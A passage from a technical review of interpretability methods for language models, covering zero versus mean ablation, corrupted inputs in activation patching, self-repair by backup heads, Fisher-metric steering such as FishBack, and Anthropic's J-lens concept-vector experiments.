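For a typical component, then, about nine-tenths of the effect of zero ablation came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. This is a strong argument against using zero ablation to measure information. However, optimal ablation requires training a separate constant for each component, and it ignores anything a component contributes equally on every input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation to remove this constant part too, partly because mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads. It interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the head when nothing replaces it.

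Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these interventions on one scale. They studied neurons that help a model judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. If a neuron has the value a on one statement and a* on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing a with c gives the dose

λ = 2(m − c) / (a* − a)

A dose of 1 changes nothing, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. Strong steering corresponds to doses below −1.

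Suppose a neuron has the value 8 on a true statement and 4 on the false one. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of −3, which pushes the neuron well past its value for "false". The false statement gets a dose of +3, which strengthens the signal for "false". Zero ablation therefore sends a strong "false" signal for both statements instead of removing the neuron's signal. Mean ablation, with a mean of 6, gives both a dose of 0, but it can give a large dose to a pair whose values are close together and far from the overall mean. In the experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, the dose from mean ablation reached a magnitude of 5.1.

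Zero ablation can also create an activation that no input produces, as Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, points out.

### Choosing the corrupted input and the output score

Interchange avoids arbitrary constants, but it requires a second input, which researchers often make by corrupting the first. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the result depends heavily on how researchers corrupt the input. They studied where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. When they corrupted the subject with random noise and restored the original activations of a few MLP layers at a time, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum, the peak was two to five times lower.

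Noise may disrupt the model's normal processing. On the name task, the heads that copy the right name usually give it 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

The results also depend on which word the experimenter corrupts. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of three important heads, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every method.

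The choice of output score can also cause a component to be missed. One attention head in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of the right name. After the prompt was corrupted, the model gave that name a probability of only 0.03, so restoring the head could lower the probability by at most 0.03, and the head went undetected. The difference between the two names' logits did reveal the head, because it has no lower limit. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference and corrupting prompts by replacing words with similar ones.

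*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied many such choices at once, again on the name task in GPT-2 Small. It combined search methods, ablation values, corrupted inputs, output scores and other settings from published work in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, a set of connections that supposedly explains the behaviour. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers.

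Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about its layers and size. Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73% of the time. This fell to 59% when both settings used the same output score, but only to 70% when they used the same ablation value. Much of the disagreement was about size. Among circuits of equal size, the main group of layers differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

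These figures probably overstate the instability of real interventions, because the search methods estimated effects from gradients. But this estimation is unlikely to be the only cause of the instability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores vary between inputs even when researchers measure the effects exactly.

Two different circuits may also describe one mechanism equally well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common and rare words. The circuits differed, but in all except the smallest model, the connections that appeared in the circuits for most word groups were enough to recover at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Mahale tested this explanation and found almost no agreement in what the circuits did. The studies may not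 conflict, since Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the search method fixed, while Mahale varied the method.

### Self-repair

When an experimenter removes a component, later components may make up for part of the loss. This effect, known as self-repair or the Hydra effect, can make a component look unimportant even though the model normally uses it.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads compensate for removed heads on the name task. Three heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name to the output. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for that name, measured as a logit difference, only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

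One way to exclude compensation by later layers is to measure direct effects. The simplest method is to multiply a head's output by the unembedding vectors of the two names, which shows how much the head itself adds to the logit difference. However, this misses heads that work through later layers. Another method is to remove a component while holding later ones at their original outputs. When Gong and colleagues held the eight backup heads fixed in this way, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, bringing the total loss to about 0.85, three times as large as before.

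Joint ablation also exposes the backups. Removing the three main heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. But a model with 144 heads has almost half a million sets of three, so researchers can't try every combination. Gong and colleagues instead start from a known set of components. They measure how much every other component matters before and after removing that set, then rank those components by the increase. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method they tested. The ranking worked less well elsewhere, with an average rank correlation with measured repair of only 0.12 across 12 tests on four mechanisms.

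The backups seem to respond to what is removed, not just to how much damage the removal does. Other three-head removals that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) came to the same conclusion for an image model.

Normalisation could also produce apparent repair, since removing a large vector from the residual stream can scale up everything that remains. But when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation denominators fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

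Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of self-repair isn't a reaction to damage. Suppose an early neuron adds 2 to the output and a later one always subtracts half of that amount. The output is 2 − 1 = 1. If we remove the early neuron, the later one has nothing to subtract, and the output falls to 0. The direct loss is 2 but the total loss is 1, so the later neuron appears to have repaired half the damage, although it followed the same rule throughout.

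To test this, they varied the dose to the early neurons. The response of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump, while a component that always opposes the early neurons should respond linearly. Of 81 later directions in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the early neurons. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted responses at the doses in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). On the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, and all seven were the opposing kind.

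This is good evidence that some self-repair consists of existing opposition, but it doesn't rule out true backups. Direct connections may not explain all self-repair either. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that certain backup heads became more active when it removed earlier heads entirely, but not when it cut only the direct connections to the backups.

Which measurement to trust depends on the explanation. In the subtraction example, the early neuron's net contribution to the output is only 1, so the total effect is correct and the direct effect of 2 is too large. If a true backup takes over, the total effect shows that the model can work without the component, but it understates what the component normally does.

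## Importance as change in the output distribution: information geometry

Steering experiments usually compare pushes of equal Euclidean length, but that length depends on the units in which a network stores its activations. In the four-coordinate example, storing h3 on a scale a hundred times larger changed the ranking of the directions but none of the outputs. Output probabilities do not depend on the internal coordinates, so information geometry, the study of distances between probability distributions, measures a push by how far it moves those probabilities.

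### A metric for probabilities

This helps only if there is a good reason to measure changes in probability one way rather than another. Picozzi relies on a theorem by the mathematician N. N. Chentsov, which singles out the Fisher–Rao metric. If a small change adds uᵢ to the probability pᵢ of outcome i, its squared length is

Σ uᵢ² / pᵢ

Chentsov required that splitting an outcome in fixed proportions leave all lengths unchanged, because the split adds no information. Suppose two tokens have a 50% chance each, and a push shifts them to 55% and 45%. The squared Fisher–Rao length of this shift is 0.05²/0.5 + 0.05²/0.5 = 0.01. If a coin toss splits the first token into two equally likely versions, the same push shifts the probabilities from 25%, 25% and 50% to 27.5%, 27.5% and 45%. The squared Fisher–Rao length is still 0.01, but the ordinary squared distance falls from 0.005 to 0.00375. Up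 to a constant factor, Fisher–Rao is the only metric that leaves lengths unchanged under every such split.

For small changes, KL divergence is about half the squared Fisher–Rao length. Here the squared length is 0.01, and half of that is 0.0050, the KL divergence found earlier for the same shift.

In the theorem, tokens are labels without meanings. If "large" and "never" start with the same probability, moving 1% of the probability from "big" to "large" has the same length as moving it from "big" to "never". A researcher who cares about meaning needs a rule for how different two tokens are in meaning.

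### From logits to activations

The softmax function computes each probability as pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where z contains the logits. Let d be a small change in the logits, and let d̄ = Σ pⱼdⱼ be its average under the current probabilities. Each probability then changes by about pᵢ(dᵢ − d̄). Substituting this into the Fisher–Rao formula gives

Σ pᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)² = d′Hd, where H = diag(p) − pp′

Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. The squared length is the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes. The exact KL divergence is log(Σ pᵢ exp(dᵢ)) − d̄, and its leading term is half this variance, ½ d′Hd.

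Suppose p = (0.5, 0.499, 0.001).

| Change in the logits | ½ d′Hd | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise all three by 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the first by 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| Raise the third by 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| Raise the first by 10 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Raise the third by 10 | 0.05 | 3.1 |

According to the formula, a unit push on the first logit changes the output distribution 250 times as much as one on the third, because the third token initially has almost no probability. For a push of 10 units, the exact changes differ by a factor of only 1.4. The third logit is somewhat like h4 in that it has little effect until the push is large.

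To apply this to an activation, let J be the Jacobian from the activation to the logits. A small push δ changes the logits by about Jδ, so

KL ≈ ½ δ′Gδ, where G = J′HJ

G is the pullback Fisher metric. If we change coordinates from h to h̃, with h = T h̃, the Jacobian J becomes JT and the push δ becomes T⁻¹δ. The factors of T cancel, so the predicted KL divergence is the same in both coordinate systems. Because G measures the effect in probabilities, it also fixes the units of the output. This avoids the problem with Gemma's normalisation gains, which made directions with little effect look dominant.

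G can also be written as the average of gg′, where g is the gradient of a token's log-probability and each token is weighted by its probability. It therefore resembles S, the average of squared slopes, but covers the whole next-token distribution. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) tested whether the whole distribution matters, using gradients with respect to a model's weights instead of its activations. They split each example's Fisher matrix into a few recurring components. A version that needed less computation, because it used only the gradient for the predicted answer, did about as well on tasks with few possible answers. On tasks with many possible answers, it missed components that affected the answers the model didn't predict.

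The approximation works well for small pushes. Picozzi compared predicted and measured KL divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, covering 11 models from six families. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

The approximation ½ δ′Gδ also works for some natural-sized changes. In 303 ablations of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-410M, where δ is the change the ablation made, its rank correlation with the measured KL divergence was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for the strength of the feature's activation. All the features came from one layer, and ablating one active feature is a fairly mild change, so this result may not hold for ablations of whole heads or layers.

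### The least disturbing push

An experimenter often wants to change one thing and leave everything else alone. Let q be the gradient of the quantity to change, such as a probe's score. We want the push δ that changes this quantity by ρ, so that q′δ = ρ, at the lowest cost ½ δ′Gδ. At the minimum, no small adjustment that preserves q′δ can lower the cost, so the gradient of the cost, Gδ, must be a multiple of q. If G is invertible, this gives

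δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (q′G⁻¹q)

and the cost is ρ² / (2q′G⁻¹q). If we measure the cost by Euclidean length instead, the best push is along q itself.

Suppose G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, q = (1, 1) and ρ = 0.1. The Euclidean push is (0.05, 0.05), which disturbs the output by 0.126. The least disturbing push is (0.001, 0.099), which disturbs it by 0.005, about 25 times less, because it moves mostly along the coordinate to which the output is less sensitive. If q = (1, 0), both methods give the same push, (0.1, 0). The correction therefore helps only when the target depends on several directions that differ in how much they disturb the output.

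The direction G⁻¹q maximises (v′q)² / v′Gv, which is the general scoring formula with M = qq′ and R = G. When researchers rank directions by their effect on the output, they instead set M = G. A large v′Gv therefore raises a direction's score when the goal is to find what affects the output, and lowers it when the goal is a precise steering vector.

### Probes and activations are different kinds of vector

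*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to the final activation, just before the logits. It points out that adding a probe's weights to an activation is a type error. If the network stores the activation's third coordinate, h3, on a scale 100 times larger, the probe's third weight shrinks by the same factor, so adding the weights to the activation is no longer the same intervention.

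Turning weights into a push requires a matrix that transforms correctly when the coordinates change. Haufe and colleagues' formula for activation patterns uses the covariance C, which gives the change in the activation that accompanies the property in the data. Information geometry uses the inverse of G, which gives the change that disturbs the output least. Both conversions are independent of the coordinates, but they generally give different directions.

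Park and colleagues propose dual steering for larger changes. It uses φ(λ), the average of the tokens' unembedding vectors weighted by the probabilities that the final activation λ gives them. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of the probe β to λ, while dual steering adds it to φ(λ) and then finds the activation whose φ equals the sum. The gradient of the KL divergence from the original distribution is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), where λ₀ is the original activation. At the activation with the lowest divergence for a given probe score, this gradient must be a multiple of β. Dual steering therefore finds this activation even for large changes, provided it exists.

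Park and colleagues also prove that, under an additional condition, dual steering changes unrelated predictions as little as possible. For example, changing the gender after "He is my" should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". The condition is that the odds between the two words are the same for every pair like "father" and "mother", which is unlikely to hold exactly in a real model. In their example from Gemma-3-4B, which uses a probe for third-person verbs, ordinary steering moved a good deal of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

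The two descriptions also give different midpoints between two activations. Suppose one context gives "Paris" 79%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 20%, and another swaps the two cities. Averaging the logits gives each city 24% and "the" 53%, because it favours tokens that both contexts allow. Averaging the probabilities gives each city 40% and "the" 20%. Park and colleagues observed the same contrast in an image-text model, where averaging the activations for "a black dog" and "a white dog" strongly favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog.

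### The causal inner product

The causal inner product, proposed earlier by Park and colleagues, uses one fixed metric for all inputs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that it is meant to make concept directions perpendicular when the concepts can vary independently, as gender and language can. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes it for two unembedding directions u and v as u′Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary.

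The metric also lets researchers compare directions for tokens with directions for contexts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) centres the unembedding vectors and multiplies them by an invertible matrix A, then multiplies the final activations by the inverse transpose of A. These changes cancel in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same, and both kinds of vector share one space with an ordinary inner product.

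Σ gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight. At the final activation, G is also a covariance of the unembedding vectors, but it weights each token by its current probability. Σ is therefore the Fisher metric of a model that assigns every token the same probability. In the three-token example, this metric would give the same value, 0.11, for a unit push on any of the logits, although the third token hardly matters in that context. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly objects that the causal inner product is the same for every input, and proposes an alternative based on the activations. However, a fixed metric is simpler to use, and Σ is usually invertible.

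### FishBack

Steering normally takes place in the middle of a network, where the geometry of the final activation does not apply directly. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) uses the full pullback metric there. It reports tests on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B with three changes to English verbs: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran".

The experiment used contexts in which the model was already likely to produce one of the relevant verb forms. Each method had to raise the share of the target form to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. At each level, KL divergence measured how much the probabilities of all other tokens had changed relative to one another. The table shows each alternative's divergence divided by FishBack's, so a value above 1 favours FishBack. The brackets show the range containing the middle half of the cases.

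| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (CAA) | 1.42 [0.81–3.03] | 2.22 [0.88–5.66] | 1.77 [0.94–5.19] |
| Single pair of prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 [2.32–30.89] | 3.50 [1.63–10.98] | 2.93 [1.38–8.47] |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 [1.11–5.59] | 3.08 [1.05–7.91] | 3.61 [1.37–9.44] |
| ReFT | 2.67 [1.36–8.52] | 2.20 [0.89–5.60] | 1.93 [0.94–5.87] |
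| Representation Surgery | 1.97 [1.16–4.99] | 2.75 [1.06–7.07] | 2.11 [1.00–5.72] |
| Best of these in each case | 1.25 [0.75–2.63] | 1.64 [0.75–4.35] | 1.49 [0.89–4.29] |
| Euclidean version of FishBack | 1.30 [1.03–1.82] | 1.79 [0.90–5.13] | 2.45 [1.38–4.84] |

The last row is the best test of the metric, because the Euclidean version uses the same gradient q and step-by-step procedure. In this comparison the metric helps, but by much less than the 6.5-fold gain over ActAdd. The results also vary widely, and on Llama the Euclidean version did better in about 30% of cases.

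The results for the two larger models apply only to their early and middle layers. About three-quarters of the way through each model, almost all of the advantage disappeared, with only one of 18 comparisons still significant in Llama and two of 18 in Qwen.

Wang and colleagues fixed the angle between the push and q, at about 73° in GPT-2 and 60° in the larger models, and used G only to choose which way to turn. They did this because the optimal direction can have such a small component along q that reaching the target would take an enormous push. In the larger models, the optimal direction typically lay only about 30–47° from q, so the push turned further from q than the optimal direction does. The table therefore tests the formula only indirectly. On Qwen, the Euclidean version reached only 23–36% of its targets, and the 2.45 figure covers only cases in which both versions succeeded.

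Picozzi found larger gains using smaller pushes and no fixed angle. On average across 11 models, Euclidean pushes caused about 12 times as much unwanted change as corrected pushes a quarter of the way through the network, and 6.6 times as much three-quarters of the way through. The formula also predicted the gain well, with a median ratio of measured to predicted gain of 0.967.

These results depend on the Jacobian. Wang and colleagues applied the final layer's metric at an intermediate layer without accounting for the layers in between. In GPT-2 and Qwen, this produced 1.35 to 3.56 times as much unwanted change as the full pullback. The evidence for Llama was inconclusive. In both larger models, the resulting direction was almost parallel to q, so the correction had little effect.

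Their theory also shows why the angle between two steering vectors can be misleading. If two vectors change the target equally and one is optimal, the other changes the output distribution by an additional ½ e′Ge, where e is the difference between the vectors. Even when e is large, this additional change is almost zero if e lies along directions that hardly affect the output.

### Agreement between models

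If hidden coordinates are partly arbitrary, outputs should be a better basis than activations for comparing models. Picozzi tested this on ten models, including transformers and recurrent networks. For each model, he computed the Fisher–Rao distance between the next-token distributions for every pair among 200 sentence openings. The order of these distances was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. For distances between activations, the average correlation was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer.

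Training explains part of this gap. All language models learn to predict similar text, and Picozzi proves that two models that predict accurately enough must have similar output distances. No comparable guarantee holds for their activations. The 0.88 therefore shows that the models make similar distinctions between contexts, but not that they compute them in similar ways.

Activation scores also depend on how researchers process the activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, from November 2026, compared 23 language models using J-lens vectors, which show how an activation affects the output. The similarity of these vectors between models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.50 in the first layers to 0.78 in the late layers. Raw activations scored slightly lower in the late layers, at 0.76, but clipping their extreme values raised their score to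 0.88, above that of the J-lens vectors.

The same study found that language and vision models also align, in that a single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately converts one model's J-lens vectors into the other's. The researchers computed the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only Llama model and rotated it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL. When they added the result to a photo of a dog, Qwen3-VL answered "elephant". Rotated vectors also steered image classifiers trained without text towards classes that were left out when fitting the rotation.

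This weakens the case against Euclidean length. Unlike arbitrary changes of coordinates, rotations preserve lengths and angles, so we would not expect a rotation to work so well if each model's coordinates were random. Between language models, a rotation recovered 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. Training apparently leads different models to similar relative scales, even though other scales would give the same outputs.

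### The regulariser brings back a reference metric

The formula for the least disturbing push requires the inverse of G, but many directions have almost no effect on the output, and sometimes some have none. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that G's largest eigenvalue was typically 50 to 95 million times its smallest. Inverting such a matrix gives enormous weight to the directions about which it contains the least information.

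Picozzi, like Wang and colleagues, therefore replaces G with G + αR, where α is a small number and R is a reference metric, usually the identity. Using the identity brings back the Euclidean length that the method was supposed to replace.

A small example shows how much R can matter. Suppose G has 1 and 0.0001 on its diagonal, q = (1, 0.1), α is 1% of the largest eigenvalue and R is the identity. The push is then proportional to (0.99, 9.9), almost along the second coordinate. Now suppose the network computes the same function but stores the second coordinate on a scale a hundred times larger. If we use the identity again and convert the answer back to the original scale, the push is proportional to (0.99, 0.001), almost along the first coordinate.

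When Picozzi changed the coordinates and reset R to the identity, the median error was 1.23 times the length of the original direction. Transforming R along with the coordinates avoids this error, but it only preserves the original choice of R, which Picozzi acknowledges is not canonical.

Wang and colleagues set α to the median positive eigenvalue of G, which makes the result independent of the overall scale of the activations. The result can still change when a single coordinate is rescaled, as in the example. Setting R to the inverse of the covariance C would prevent this, but a measure based on outputs would then depend on a sample of texts.

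### Large pushes and later tokens

G describes small changes around one activation, so the formula can be inaccurate for large ones. In the three-token example, it underestimated the effect of a 10-unit push on the third logit by a factor of about 60. Picozzi found smaller errors in real models. When he made the intended change ten times larger, the average ratio of measured to predicted gain fell from 0.92 to 0.76.

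The predicted best direction may be more reliable than the predicted change in the output distribution. Wang and colleagues built artificial softmax models in which they could compute the optimum exactly. The predicted direction had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the true one, even for pushes far beyond the range in which they could guarantee the estimate of the output change. Real networks have more complicated nonlinearities, so researchers usually recompute G after each small step.

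G also normally covers only the next token, so it can miss information the model stores for later. In principle, one can add up the metrics for several later positions, but this takes more compute.

Picozzi's results suggest that the next-token metric is often a reasonable substitute. He averaged G over the ends of four reference prompts and used the average to find pushes that could be reused on other prompts. He tested four models, with truthfulness and resistance to flattery as the targets. For the same effect on the target, these pushes changed whole continuations of the reference prompts about 3 to 6 times less than Euclidean ones did.

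### Coordinates that the architecture does privilege

Coordinates can be changed more freely in some parts of a network than in others. Inside an MLP layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if the function is max(0, x), two neurons with inputs 1 and −1 have outputs 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45° first gives 1.41 and 0, which the function leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of the original outputs, 1 and 0. The next layer cannot undo this difference, because the rotated version keeps a negative value that the original sets to 0.

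Individual neurons are therefore natural directions in these layers, and recent work suggests that many are easy to interpret. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

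G doesn't reflect this structure. It measures only the combined effect on the output, so its leading eigenvectors may mix many neurons that each have a clear meaning. But the neurons don't provide units either, because with the function max(0, x), the architecture fixes the directions of the axes but not their scales. Multiplying a neuron's input by 100 multiplies its output by 100, and the next layer can compensate.

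In the residual stream, normalisation limits which linear changes of coordinates later weights can undo. Many models divide the stream by its root-mean-square value before each layer reads it, which is equivalent to dividing by its Euclidean length, up to a constant. Later weights can undo a rotation because it preserves this length, but they cannot by themselves undo a stretch along one coordinate, which changes it. Undoing an arbitrary linear change would require a different normalisation function, and therefore a different architecture.

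This gives Euclidean length a role in the network's computation. But one unit along h2 and one unit along h3 may still differ in importance, because later layers can respond much more strongly to one than to the other.

### Directions nearly invisible to the unembedding

Normalisation also allows a direction to affect the output without changing any logit directly. Suppose the final residual stream has two coordinates, x and n, and the model chooses between two tokens. The unembedding matrix ignores n, and after normalisation the difference between the logits is

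2x / √(x² + n²)

With x = 1 and n = 0, the difference is 2 and the preferred token has a probability of 88%. Raising n to 1 makes the stream longer, so normalisation shrinks x. The difference falls to 1.41 and the probability to 80%. This makes the model less confident without favouring either token.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons", whose unusually large output weights lie mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. These neurons affect the output mainly through the final normalisation, so a method that multiplies a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix would classify them as unimportant.

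The pullback metric includes the normalisation, so it can detect such neurons, but not at every activation. In the example, the slope of the logit difference along n is −0.71 at n = 1 but exactly zero at n = 0, so G would assign the direction no importance there, although moving one unit along it lowers the preferred token's probability by eight percentage points.

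## Do the directions a model uses carry much variance or decode well?

If the directions a model uses also carried much variance or decoded well, researchers could find them from recorded activations, without gradients or interventions. Recent experiments suggest that neither property reliably identifies these directions, although some of the experiments measure variance or effect in ways that favour their conclusions.

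### Concept vectors inside and outside the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's J-lens paper, tests variance most directly. To obtain a vector for a concept, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the vector with a nonnegative combination of 16 J-lens vectors, called its J-space component. The median component held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, defined here as its squared length.

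Ostrow and colleagues proved that averaging Jacobians ignores variance, so nothing in the J-lens forces this share to be small. The share is also not very informative by itself, because the best 16 of 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would hold about 6% of a typical vector's squared length. It is more important to know what the component does.

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it in one word. They then tried to replace the model's choice with a target item, for example soccer with rugby, by changing the activation along only one component of the two concept vectors. All the changes had the same length, and all the targets were outside the model's ten most likely answers. The first row of the table shows how often the target reached the top five.

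| Successful swaps | Pure J-lens vectors | J-space component | Remainder | Remainder, J-space clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

For the last column, they clamped the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values so that later layers could not write the concept back into the J-space. The remainder then had no effect on naming, which suggests that even its 5% worked through the J-space.

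The result in the first row is partly true by construction. A J-lens vector for "rugby" is roughly the average gradient of that word's logit, so it should be good at making the model say "rugby". The clamp has a similar problem. Near the output, a word's J-lens vector almost coincides with its unembedding vector, so holding that coordinate fixed there also nearly fixes the word's logit, which would block any route to the word.

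The two-step questions are a better test, because the model has to use the concept without naming it. In one, the answer depends on an unstated country, China, and the intervention succeeds if the model's top answer becomes the one for France. Gurnee and colleagues derived a vector for each unstated concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it through different clues. The J-space component, now built from 25 J-lens vectors, held roughly 10–15% of the variance. Intervening on it still succeeded more often than intervening on the remainder, but the ratio was about two to one instead of twelve to one. The clamp is also more informative here, because it holds the intermediate concept fixed but leaves the answer free to change, unless the answer is among the clamped words.

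In a separate experiment with raw J-lens vectors, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This makes it less likely that the vector for China already contains some of the answer.

### The choice of equal length

A component with 6.5% of a vector's squared length has about 25% of its length, while the remainder has about 97%. Giving both the same length therefore enlarges the J-space component almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The naming test measures sensitivity, so it shows that the J-space component has more effect per unit of Euclidean length, but not which component contributes more at its natural size.

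Gurnee and colleagues partly address this by testing a range of strengths. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added either the J-space component or the remainder while it read the user's message, and asked what it detected. At its best strength, the J-space component produced correct reports nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few, even at strengths several times larger, so its failure was not simply due to insufficient strength.

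The sweep changes the length of each component but not how the vector is split into components. That split also depends on the units. Suppose a concept vector is (1, 3) and the only J-lens vector is (1, 0). The J-space component is (1, 0), which has 10% of the squared length. If the network stores the second coordinate on a scale ten times smaller, the concept vector becomes (1, 0.3) and the same component has 92%, even though every output is unchanged. The normalisation in the residual stream gives some reason to use its existing units, but the 6–7% figure still depends on those units as well as on the model.

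A more decisive test would replace each component with its value from another input, without rescaling, and measure the KL divergence of the whole output distribution. Researchers could repeat the test after standardising the activations with their full covariance matrix. If the J-space component still had the larger effect, it would matter more under natural variation too.

### What the remaining variance does

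The J-space also accounts for a small share of whole activations. In the five layers that Gurnee and colleagues report, J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what an equally large set of random directions did. This is weaker evidence than the split of concept vectors, because a few very large coordinates could dominate the total variance and make almost any other set of directions look small. Concept vectors are less affected because subtracting the average over other concepts removes whatever those coordinates have in common across concepts.

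The remaining variance also affects the model's output. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

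Line lengths gave the same contrast. Swapping the J-lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties changed the model's reported character count from 46 to 65, but not where it broke the line. The model must therefore have used information about language and length that these swaps left intact. Explaining fluent text would need different directions from explaining two-step answers.

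Only a small fraction of SAE features align with the J-space, and the others mostly represent low-level syntax and bookkeeping. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that comparing individual directions does not show whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves an activation's J-space component. Losing that component, which carries 6% of the variance, would add little to the SAE's training error. Researchers could test whether the SAE loses it by adding back only the J-space part of the reconstruction error and checking whether two-step accuracy recovers.

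### Low variance in the unembedding matrix

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) make the broader claim that concepts lie in low-variance directions and syntax in high-variance ones. The study began as a test of the causal inner product, the fixed metric based on the unembedding vectors. That metric didn't help transfer concept directions between languages. With its real eigenvectors, it beat the ordinary method in 50.3% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for random eigenvectors with the same eigenvalues.

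The variance in the title is that of the unembedding vectors, not the activations. Acharya and colleagues compute Σ, the matrix behind the causal inner product, from one language's tokens without subtracting the mean. If we ignore normalisation, v′Σv is then the average squared change in those tokens' logits when v is added to the final activation. Moving the activation along a "low-variance" direction therefore changes these logits little on average, but the activations themselves may vary a little or a lot along that direction.

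They compared the vectors for 27 concepts, such as male–female and country–capital, with the eigenvectors of Σ. They added eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue until these covered half the squared length of a concept vector. On average across 17 models, those eigenvectors accounted for 92.6% of the variance in Σ, compared with 75.8% for a random vector. The random figure is above 50% because a few eigenvectors account for most of the variance, while a random vector spreads over all of them.

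This pattern held clearly in 14 models. Two small Llama models were indistinguishable from random by this measure, and OLMoE showed the opposite pattern, with 62.0% against 73.6%.

The main concept vectors are differences between average activations, and subtracting cancels whatever the two words share. That alone could remove the high-variance part, so Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis with SAE features and probes. The SAE features support their claim, but the probe evidence is less convincing. On their concentration index, where negative values mean low-variance directions, the probes in Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, close to the −0.175 for a random vector in the same model.

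To test what these directions do, they split each concept vector into its parts along the top 10% and bottom 10% of eigenvectors. They added each part separately at four depths and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

| Rise in perplexity | Strength | Top 10% | Bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
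| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 18,000% | 59,000% |

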